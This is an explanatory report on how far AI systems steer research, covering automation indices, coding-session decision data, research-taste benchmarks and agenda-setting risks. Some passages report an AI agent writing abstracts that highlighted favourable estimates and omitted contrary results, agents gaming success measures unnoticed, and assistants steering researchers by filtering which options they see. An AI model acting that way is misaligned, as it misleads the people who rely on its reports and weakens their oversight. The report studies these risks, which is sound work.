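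Persistence is only useful if the direction is good. One of the original planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 75 percent a 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. Since the Supervisor approves most proposals, it can keep an agent working in a direction that an expert would abandon.

The rule would also cause trouble in the hospital case. Suppose an agent has committed to comparing sequencing machines and then notices the change in labelling. The agent could still continue with the machines, so the Supervisor should refuse a pivot to the labels until the 60 ticks are up. A human supervisor could tell whether an agent is giving up or has found something better, but the rule is designed to leave little room for that judgement.

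### Which results to show

When people choose which results to pursue or publish, the successes they report reflect their judgement as well as the AI system's. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. It ranked the candidates, and oncologists chose five of the top 30 for laboratory tests. Three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. Nobody tested the other 25, so it isn't clear whether the oncologists' picks were better than the five highest-ranked drugs.

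In a second test, the system searched without expert feedback for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts again chose which candidates to test, and one of the three tested worked. These were early tests on cells, and many drugs that pass them later fail in patients.

The developers of The AI Scientist's second version selected its most promising complete outputs and submitted three papers to a workshop, where one scored above the acceptance threshold. Because of this selection, the result shows what the system can produce at its best, but is much weaker evidence of what a user should expect from a typical run.

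Fujimura avoided this by announcing the plan in advance and reporting every run. The plan was to count five runs after a pilot, but Fujimura departed from it after seeing three of the results, deciding to count the pilot and cancel the last run. This probably didn't make the system look better, since the pilot's paper received the lowest score from Muse and tied for the lowest from Gemini.

Reporting every paper did not stop the agent from being selective about what went into them. In one draft, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned comparisons that gave different results. In another, the abstract presented the effect of real satellite data without mentioning that shuffled data had produced changes just as large. A separate AI reviewer caught both problems because it had the full records of the run. The agent then revised the second paper to say that it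 had not established an effect.

In Station, a model also writes the final report, and its instructions let it omit negative results unless they are important to the main story. For two further questions with no existing paper to compare against, Du and Chung looked through the findings themselves and followed up on those that seemed promising. AutoDiscovery instead lists every hypothesis it tested, with the code and the change in belief. This hides less from users but leaves them with hundreds of results to sort through, and a ranking by surprise affects which ones they read first.

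| System | Where to look | What exactly to ask | Which results to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Scientist writes the goal | AI proposes and ranks hypotheses; scientist can intervene | Scientist chooses from the ranking |
| The AI Scientist, both versions | People choose a subfield | AI | People chose which of version 2's papers to submit |
| AutoDiscovery, unguided | People supply a dataset | AI, guided by surprise | People choose from a full list |
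| AutoDiscovery, with expert notes | People supply a dataset | AI, guided by surprise and the notes | People choose from a full list |
| Fujimura's five runs | Person gives a broad hint | AI, using a person's criteria | Person reports every paper; AI chooses what goes in each |
| Station | People set the main question | AI chooses directions; AI Supervisor can block early pivots | AI writes the report; people screen findings on the two further questions |

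In the table, people make most of their decisions before a run starts or after it ends. Co-Scientist is the main exception, since the scientist can redirect it while it works. In the breast cancer study, the oncologist's notes could influence only the next run. At an event described in Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), Majumder argued that current agents are hard to steer during long investigations. Without starting again, researchers may need to add a dataset, replace a tool or point the agent towards a finding it had passed over.

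## How much research do AI systems already lead?

Fujimura's agent and Station show what AI systems can decide when researchers let them, but not how often people hand them such decisions in ordinary work. Some of the most detailed figures on that come from AI companies, which use their own models to help build the next ones. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

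### How Anthropic built its index

The estimate belongs to a set of three measurements that the company published in September 2026 in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two concern the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure:

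1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, messages on the chat service Slack and other documents.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the most specific categories, which works out at about 40 sampled tasks each.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much they used AI.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation from AL0 to AL5.

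The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. The last column of the table applies Epoch's definitions to the hospital case.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | The researcher compares the hospitals alone |
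| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | A chatbot suggests a statistical test |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The AI drafts code and the researcher checks all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together | The AI runs each comparison the researcher asks for |
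| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to find out why the model fails, the AI picks the comparisons and reports back |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The AI investigates and the laboratory uses its answer unreviewed |

In August, Claude was at AL3 or above for more than 90 percent of the work but never reached AL5. If 26 percent was at AL4, at least 64 percent was at AL3.

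### Leading a task without choosing it

Work at AL4 is AI-led, but whoever writes the high-level request has usually chosen the question. The AI may decide every next step while a person controls the agenda and the question, as at Level 4 of Zimmer and colleagues' scale.

Under Epoch AI's definition, Claude can lead a task by writing and testing software that a researcher asked for in one sentence. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction AI research should take, but Epoch AI's definition doesn't require that.

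Suppose a team does twenty tasks. A researcher chooses which training method to test, and Claude works from short instructions to do the other nineteen, such as writing the code, watching the runs and plotting the results. Claude leads 95 percent of the tasks, but the researcher steers the project. Now suppose the researcher does those nineteen tasks and asks Claude to pick the method, then approves its choice after a quick look. Claude leads only 5 percent of the tasks, but it has much more influence over the project's direction.

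We would therefore learn more about steering from a breakdown by type of task than from the total. Epoch AI tried to list separately the tasks that need research taste, the ability to judge which leads are worth pursuing before the results are in. One of its examples is deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. If Claude reached AL4 mainly on tasks like that, the 26 percent would mean something very different than if it did so mainly on debugging.

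Work at AL4 also isn't necessarily good enough to use as it stands, since the definition allows for human correction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Can the 26 percent be trusted?

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the line between AL3 and AL4 is especially blurry. If a researcher corrects an agent three times in an afternoon, that could count as close direction (AL3) or supervision (AL4). Most of Anthropic's work is near this line, so a small bias in the rater could change the result a lot. Suppose 91 percent of the work is at AL3 or above, but only 13 percent is really at AL4. A rater that mistook one in six of the AL3 tasks for AL4 would report 26 percent at AL4.

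The rater is also an Anthropic model, judging how much work Anthropic's models do. It may share blind spots with the Claude model that gathered the evidence. Both models depend on written records, which probably capture what an agent did better than decisions researchers made in conversation. This could make the human share of the decisions look smaller than it was.

The increase since February is harder to explain by a constant rater bias, which would have moved some of February's tasks up too, yet that month's figure was below 1 percent. This assumes that Anthropic rated both months in the same way and that much of February's work was already at AL3. If much of it was at AL3, many tasks may have moved above that level at about the same time, and the large rise could reflect a fairly modest change in how people worked with Claude.

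Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and says that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk assessors. A useful check would be to have people rate a sample of the tasks they did without seeing Claude's ratings.

People's own impressions have problems too. In May 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that it had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. The newer index uses ratings of work records instead of staff opinions, which avoids some of these problems but makes the result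 depend on the rater.

METR later spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

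This supports the view that AI now matters a great deal to Anthropic's research, but it doesn't confirm the 26 percent, because AI can speed up research without leading it. For example, an agent could halve the time each experiment takes while people still choose all the experiments.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the ones Claude already leads. If the remaining tasks mostly involve choosing research directions, progress may depend on how well models make those choices, which Anthropic has studied separately.

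### Who decides in a coding session?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) looks at decisions more directly. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

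| Decision | What it covers | Example from the hospital case | Average share made by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | What to do, which approach to take, what counts as done | Compare tissue preparation first | About 70% |
| Execution | Which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run | Which command loads the patient records | About 20% |

So people mostly decided what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude can still lead a task at AL4 this way, because a user can make the main planning decisions in the opening request and leave the rest to the agent. Also, one set of figures covers Claude Code users in general, mostly before the rise in Anthropic's index, while the other covers work inside Anthropic.

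However, planning is a broad category that includes the research question, the overall approach and the test of success, and the percentage counts every decision equally. If a user makes seven planning decisions and Claude makes three, Claude's three could be minor details or could include a pivot to the labels. Attributing each decision to one side also hides who proposed it.

Claude took more actions, such as reading a file or running a command, between instructions when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per instruction in sessions where the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions.

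People with more expertise in a task also got more work from each instruction. The model rated users' expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

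Much of this gap seems to come from differences other than expertise. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions and 63 percent more output, far less than the raw differences. Part of the remaining gap may come from how expertise was measured, since precise directions count as a sign of expertise and probably also let an agent work longer before it needs help.

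More output isn't necessarily more useful, but experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else's.

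The relevant expertise was knowledge of the subject rather than programming skill. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong. In the hospital case, someone who knows how doctors measure a patient's response might be more likely than a stronger programmer to realise that the labels matter. However, the study can't prove that expertise causes success. It also measured whether users achieved their goals, not whether those goals were worthwhile.

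It also left out sessions in which Claude works without a person, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the planning decisions once such work has started, so 70 percent may be too high an estimate for all use of the agent.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

Another laboratory could measure AI's share of its work differently from Anthropic, in which case the two figures might not be comparable. Suppose it counted code changes and reported that a person had to steer or contribute to 90 percent of them. Comparing the remaining 10 percent with Anthropic's 26 percent would not show that Claude had taken over more than twice as much.

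But the two measures treat human involvement differently. At AL4, a person still supervises the work and redirects it when needed. If an engineer told an agent to try a different approach halfway through a task, that kind of work could count toward both the 26 percent rated AI-led on Anthropic's index and the 90 percent of code changes that needed a person.

The remaining 10 percent can't be compared with AL5 either, although it sounds closer to that level, where Anthropic found nothing. A code change can be a tiny part of a task. An agent might fix a broken test without help during a project that a person directs every day. Research also includes work that never appears as code changes, such as reading, planning and interpreting results.

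General statements from laboratories are even harder to compare. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement in late November 2026 as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. In this process, AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Helping to design a model could mean choosing a research direction or only working out the details of one that a person chose.

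### Beyond AI research

These figures are weak evidence about other sciences. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so agents can carry out most of the steps and leave detailed records. In the breast cancer study, by contrast, AutoDiscovery could find a pattern in patient data, but people had to test tumour tissue in a laboratory.

Life, physical and social scientists were among the five largest occupational groups that Anthropic's coding study could identify. In sessions that produced code, every large group's rate of verified success was within seven percentage points of software workers' rate. But the 70 and 20 percent figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether a biologist leaves more of the planning to Claude than a programmer does. They also leave out anything the biologist decided at the bench before opening the program.

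*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several other measures for AI companies, including how researchers divide their time, which could be used in any field. If the people in the hospital case spent fewer hours running analyses and more hours choosing between questions, AI would probably have taken over execution and left the steering to them. If they spent fewer hours on both, it would be worth finding out who was choosing the questions.

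## How well do models judge what is worth pursuing?

Whether a researcher should let an AI system choose the next step, or even the question, depends partly on the system's research taste. Several groups tried to measure this in 2026, and their results vary widely by type of decision.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compared next-step decisions by Claude models with those of the company's own researchers. Anthropic reviewed sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the session before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged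 whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, won 51 percent of these comparisons. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent, which is about 17 more of the 129 comparisons. Both models were tested on the same moments, so this is reasonable evidence that models are getting better at choosing next steps.

Anthropic deliberately compared models with researchers at moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the comparison isn't evidence that models choose better. Suppose a researcher has three sensible options and picks the only one that leads nowhere. A model that picked among the three at random would do better two times in three. The judge also had hindsight about what went wrong with the researcher's choice. Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it never came to light.

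Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it doesn't seem to favour other Claude models automatically. Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how often the judge would prefer a model's suggestions over a whole project. If one in ten of the researcher's moves is a detour, and the judge prefers the model's suggestion for 64 percent of detours and 20 percent of other moves, it would prefer the model's suggestion 0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20, or about 24 percent, of the time overall. Detours would have to make up 68 percent of the researcher's moves for that figure to reach half.

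This calculation slightly underrates the model, since suggesting the same strong move as the researcher doesn't count as beating it. Still, it suggests that a model is more useful for a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher. The second opinion helps most when the researcher is about to take a detour, but nobody knows at the time that it is a detour.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested longer sequences of decisions. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into trees of subtopics, studies and results, and had models work through them as if the research were still to be done. The model proposes a subtopic, designs a study and reads the result. Then it decides whether to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or stop and draw conclusions. If a proposal doesn't match any step the paper allows at that point, the model gets a hint, and the fourth hint reveals the answer.

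Five models from 2025 visited only 26 to 35 percent of the subtopics. They probably stopped too early, since the hints always let them continue. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which covered 35 percent on its lowest reasoning setting and 32 percent on its highest.

Cui also inserted false results that contradicted the papers. Many of the models did about as well as chance when they saw such a result by itself and had to say whether it was valid. They sometimes did even worse in the middle of an investigation, where they had to ask for the study to be repeated. In the hospital case, a model like this might accept a spurious difference between two sequencing machines and plan the next week's work around it.

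Newer models may well do better. The scoring is also strict, because a good idea that the paper's authors didn't have counts as a miss. On the other hand, all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended, so they may have done well on the older ones partly by remembering them.

### Choosing between directions

A pivot requires judging directions whose results may be months away. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project and asked them to choose between two directions for it. One was listed as future work in the project's own paper. The other came from the future work in a similar paper, after a model had checked that it was a plausible next step. For example, one project had trained agents to search biomedical papers. Its listed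 future work was to give the agents more of the tools that scientists use, such as citation tracing. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Trehan and Chopra therefore presented each of their 80 pairs twice, in opposite orders, and counted a preference as stable only if the model chose the same direction both times. A model that guessed at random would choose the authors' direction twice in 25 percent of pairs, the alternative twice in 25 percent, and each once in 50 percent. The table includes six of the eight models. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, uses the same safeguard.

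| Model | Authors' direction both times | Alternative both times | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

The first column shows how often each model agreed with the authors, which isn't necessarily how often it picked the better direction. Authors may choose a direction because it suits their equipment or interests, and the alternative is something that other researchers thought worth doing in a related project. Nobody carried out both to see which was better. A standard measure of text similarity also put the authors' direction closer to the project description in 64 of the 80 pairs. A program that always picked the closer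 text, without judging whether either direction was worth pursuing, would therefore have agreed with the authors 80 percent of the time, more often than any of the models did.

People disagree with the authors too. In a small pilot, ten people with a median of three years' experience in machine learning judged 23 of the pairs. When they made a choice, they chose the authors' direction 61 percent of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure isn't comparable with the first column. A fairer comparison also gives a model half a point when its choice changed with the order, because it picked the authors' direction one time out of two. Scored this way, the eight models range from 55 to 76 percent. The pilot had too few people and pairs to establish whether people or models agree with the authors more.

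The models also tended to disagree with the authors about the same pairs. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models stably preferred the alternative. If their disagreements had been unrelated, this would have happened in only about ten. The models may share a bias, or the alternative may have been better in those pairs. In either case, a researcher who gets the same recommendation from two models shouldn't treat it as two independent opinions. In 35 of the 169 stable disagreements, a model wanted to test a method more widely or at a larger scale when the authors wanted to improve or apply it. Trehan and Chopra caution that they didn't adjust for how often the pairs offered each kind of choice.

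A test with right and wrong answers needs pairs of proposals where experts agree which is better, and such pairs are hard to find. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68 percent of the time.

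Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17 percent of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but researchers who value novelty differently may reasonably keep disagreeing.

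For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. To estimate how well another expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. The higher-scoring proposal was the one the first researcher preferred 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the first researcher 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. These pairs had an unusually clear favourite, so experts would probably agree less often about an ordinary choice between two projects.

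Part of the models' trouble was that they favored proposals that answered their question about AI safety more directly, although the instructions said not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. In the hospital case, a model with this habit would rate a comparison of sequencing machines above a study of the labels, because the comparison answers the researcher's question more directly.

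Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But a model that guessed on all 92 pairs could easily score anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's lead over the others may be partly luck.

The test conditions may have been too hard for both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 scored 48 percent on its lowest reasoning setting and 60 percent on its highest, but more reasoning didn't consistently help the other models.

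### When somebody carries out the idea

Even a proposal that experts like may fail when tried. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, compares research ideas from a language model with ideas from human experts after implementation. According to *Beyond Autonomy*, the abstract of a 2026 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, the model's ideas seemed more novel than the experts' as proposals, but their scores dropped significantly after implementation and the advantage disappeared.

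In the hospital case, for example, a model might propose recovering each patient's true response from old scans. This would sound more original than recounting the labels, but somebody would then find out that the hospital had kept no scans. The finding is also a reason to be careful with the high novelty scores in Yu and Qiu's experiment with half-formed ideas, since nobody carried out those proposals.

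Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, found a similar tension between originality and feasibility among AI systems. When run on GPT-5.4, an idea generator from Si's earlier work averaged 7.2 out of 10 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility. The AI Scientist's idea generator scored 4.7 and 7.9. Yu and colleagues' own system, which maps the concepts in up to 20 papers and develops an idea from them in several steps, scored 6.8 and 5.0.

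They then had the same coding agent carry out ideas from several AI systems on a set of machine-learning tasks and a set of biomedical ones. In both sets, their own system's ideas won more pairwise comparisons than those of any other AI system. Since the same agent did the work each time, this suggests that how a system forms ideas affects the results and not just how the proposals read. But every task came with a measure of success, so the experiment couldn't show whether the systems would choose a worthwhile task.

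The scores for originality came from other language models. When Yu and colleagues compared such scores with experts' ratings of the same ideas, the correlation was only 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking. A model asked to sort a hundred ideas by originality will therefore probably rank some low that an expert would have put near the top.

### When people set the goal

Models do much better once people have chosen a problem and a way to score progress. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to get the best performance from the strong model using only the weak model's supervision. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance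 after training on correct answers. If the weak model got 60 percent of answers right and the strong model trained on correct answers got 80 percent, reaching 70 percent would close half the gap.

Two researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, and they proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. In the example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 percent and the agents 79.4 percent.

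The agents had some advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for two people in an ordinary week, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which Anthropic describes as the only meaningful human role.

Claude also does well on a simpler test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks, so people set both the goal and the measure of success in advance. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

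Success in experiments like these could come from good judgement or from fast, tireless coding. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate the two in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data, each with a score to improve. The model or person under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everybody, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

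Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computing a person or model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs all 40 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They recruited 24 researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt for comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching the expert's score in about 17 hours. The average model attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt.

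The best model now chooses better than the best of several experts when deciding what to try next to raise a score. This is a much fairer comparison than Anthropic's 129 moments, because people and models started from the same point and somebody carried out their choices. But it covers only a narrow kind of research, since every task was in AI and gave quick, reliable feedback.

Models seem to become much less efficient when they can't see a score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the running scores, and said only that they would score the final submission. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have slowed down as much. Some research also lacks a running score, such as finding out why a model fails at one hospital.

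Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Suppose a new correction raises accuracy at the hospital from 71 to 73 percent. If identical runs can differ by three points, the researcher should repeat the run before spending a week on the correction, but a model might not suggest that. Cui's models had similar trouble with false results.

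None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the model submissions adjusted a known recipe or combined known methods. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent adjusted a recipe, 72 percent combined methods and 8 percent changed the structure of a method. The tasks may just reward competent combination, in which case they can't show who is better at inventing something.

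In another of their tests, models predicted an experiment's score from its description and the earlier scores in the same attempt. Assuming that the score wouldn't change gave an average error of 0.61, in units of the typical change between earlier experiments. Random variation makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models closed half of the gap between those two figures, so they can often tell which experiments aren't worth running, but their predictions are still off by a fair amount.

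### What nobody has measured

Sorting the evidence by decision gives a more useful answer than a single verdict on whether models have taste.

| Decision | How well models judge | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiment to try, given a goal and a score | Better than the best experts tested | Eight tasks, all in AI research |
| Next step in an open-ended investigation | Improving | No comparison on typical decisions |
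| Whether to trust a result | Weak | A review of transcripts, and tests of 2025 models |
| When to stop | Weak in 2025 models | One benchmark, in neuroscience |
| Which proposal to back | Near chance for most models | One field, and experts often disagree |
| Which problem to work on | Unmeasured | – |

The gap in the last row has practical causes. A good choice of problem may take years to produce results, and by then the models that made it are obsolete. Researchers could test models on old problems with known outcomes, but those outcomes may be in the models' training data. Citation counts are a poor substitute for outcomes. Trehan and Chopra cite earlier research which found that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the work.

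Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals, in both engineering and research. It also suggests that research taste might be something models fail at for a while and then learn, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51 to 64 percent on next steps and the rapid improvement in designing experiments fit this prediction, but the TASTE results so far do not. When people choose the score, a model's progress on it is also weak evidence that the model could have chosen what to score.

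## How can people lose control of an agenda they still approve?

A researcher can approve every direction a project takes and still have little influence over where it goes, even if the assistant never lies or disobeys. The assistant may choose which options the researcher sees, or propose more directions than anyone can assess. Many small decisions about what to do next may add up to a change of direction that nobody chose. Over time, the researcher may also lose the skill to tell a good direction from a bad one.

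### Choosing from a shortlist

Suppose a project could go in 50 directions, and their values to the researcher are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n such directions is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so a researcher who considers all 50 can expect about 0.98 (50/51).

Suppose an assistant ranks the directions by something unrelated to the researcher's values, such as how soon each would produce a result, and shows only its top three. The best of these is worth 0.75 to the researcher on average. If the assistant proposes only one direction and the researcher accepts it, the average is 0.50. The last column shows how the chosen direction scores on the assistant's criterion, also from 0 to 1.

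| What the researcher sees | Average value to the researcher | Average score on the assistant's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 directions | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| The assistant's top three | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| The assistant's top one | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The filter has removed 47 directions and the researcher only two, so the filter has done most of the steering. The researcher still chooses freely from the shortlist of three and may know everything about each option, and a record of approvals would show the researcher making every decision.

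Political scientists call this agenda-setting power. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 80, the official can get up to 120 approved. If the fallback is 20, the official can get up to 180.

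So the official has more power when the alternative is worse. Similarly, a researcher whose project has stalled may accept almost any proposal, including a mediocre one they could turn down if they had a good project to fall back on.

Whoever sets the agenda can also keep a question off it. In *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner credits E. E. Schattschneider, and Bachrach and Baratz in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), with drawing attention to this basic strategy of political control. An assistant can keep the hospital's labels off the agenda without having to win an argument about them, by never mentioning them.

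The best reply is that researchers have more freedom than these voters. They can ask for more options, add their own or talk to a colleague. A good filter also does no harm if the researcher's favourite is on the shortlist. And some filtering is necessary because assessing proposals takes time. Suppose each assessment takes time worth 0.01. Assessing all 50 directions then yields 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48, slightly less than accepting one unread. Assessing nine is best and yields 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

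For one researcher, a filter unrelated to their values is no worse than drawing nine directions at random. But if many researchers use the same assistant, its filter would steer them all towards the same kinds of directions, while random draws would spread them out.

### More proposals than anyone can assess

Proposals pile up because they take longer to assess than to make. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with capable models, have come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Human review of code has also become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people still spent the same total time on review, each line would get an eighth as much time as before.

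Anthropic uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed, to explain the problem. Suppose following up a lead takes ten days: eight days of work, and two in which the researcher studies the results and decides what to do next. If an agent does the work ten times faster, the whole cycle takes 2.8 days, which is only 3.6 times faster. Even if the work took no time, the cycle would be at most five times faster unless the researcher also spent less time judging the results.

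In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect reviewers to miss more mistakes when they must get through large amounts of AI-generated research quickly. The proposal *Human-Guided Agentic Research* warns that researchers may also get decision fatigue, and that the way an agent presents the options may nudge a tired researcher towards one of them. Its author and some colleagues already struggle to manage a handful of agents, and have failed to notice when agents gamed the measure of success. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

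These are anecdotes, but the researchers who tried the Omakase assistant couldn't keep up with its suggestions either.

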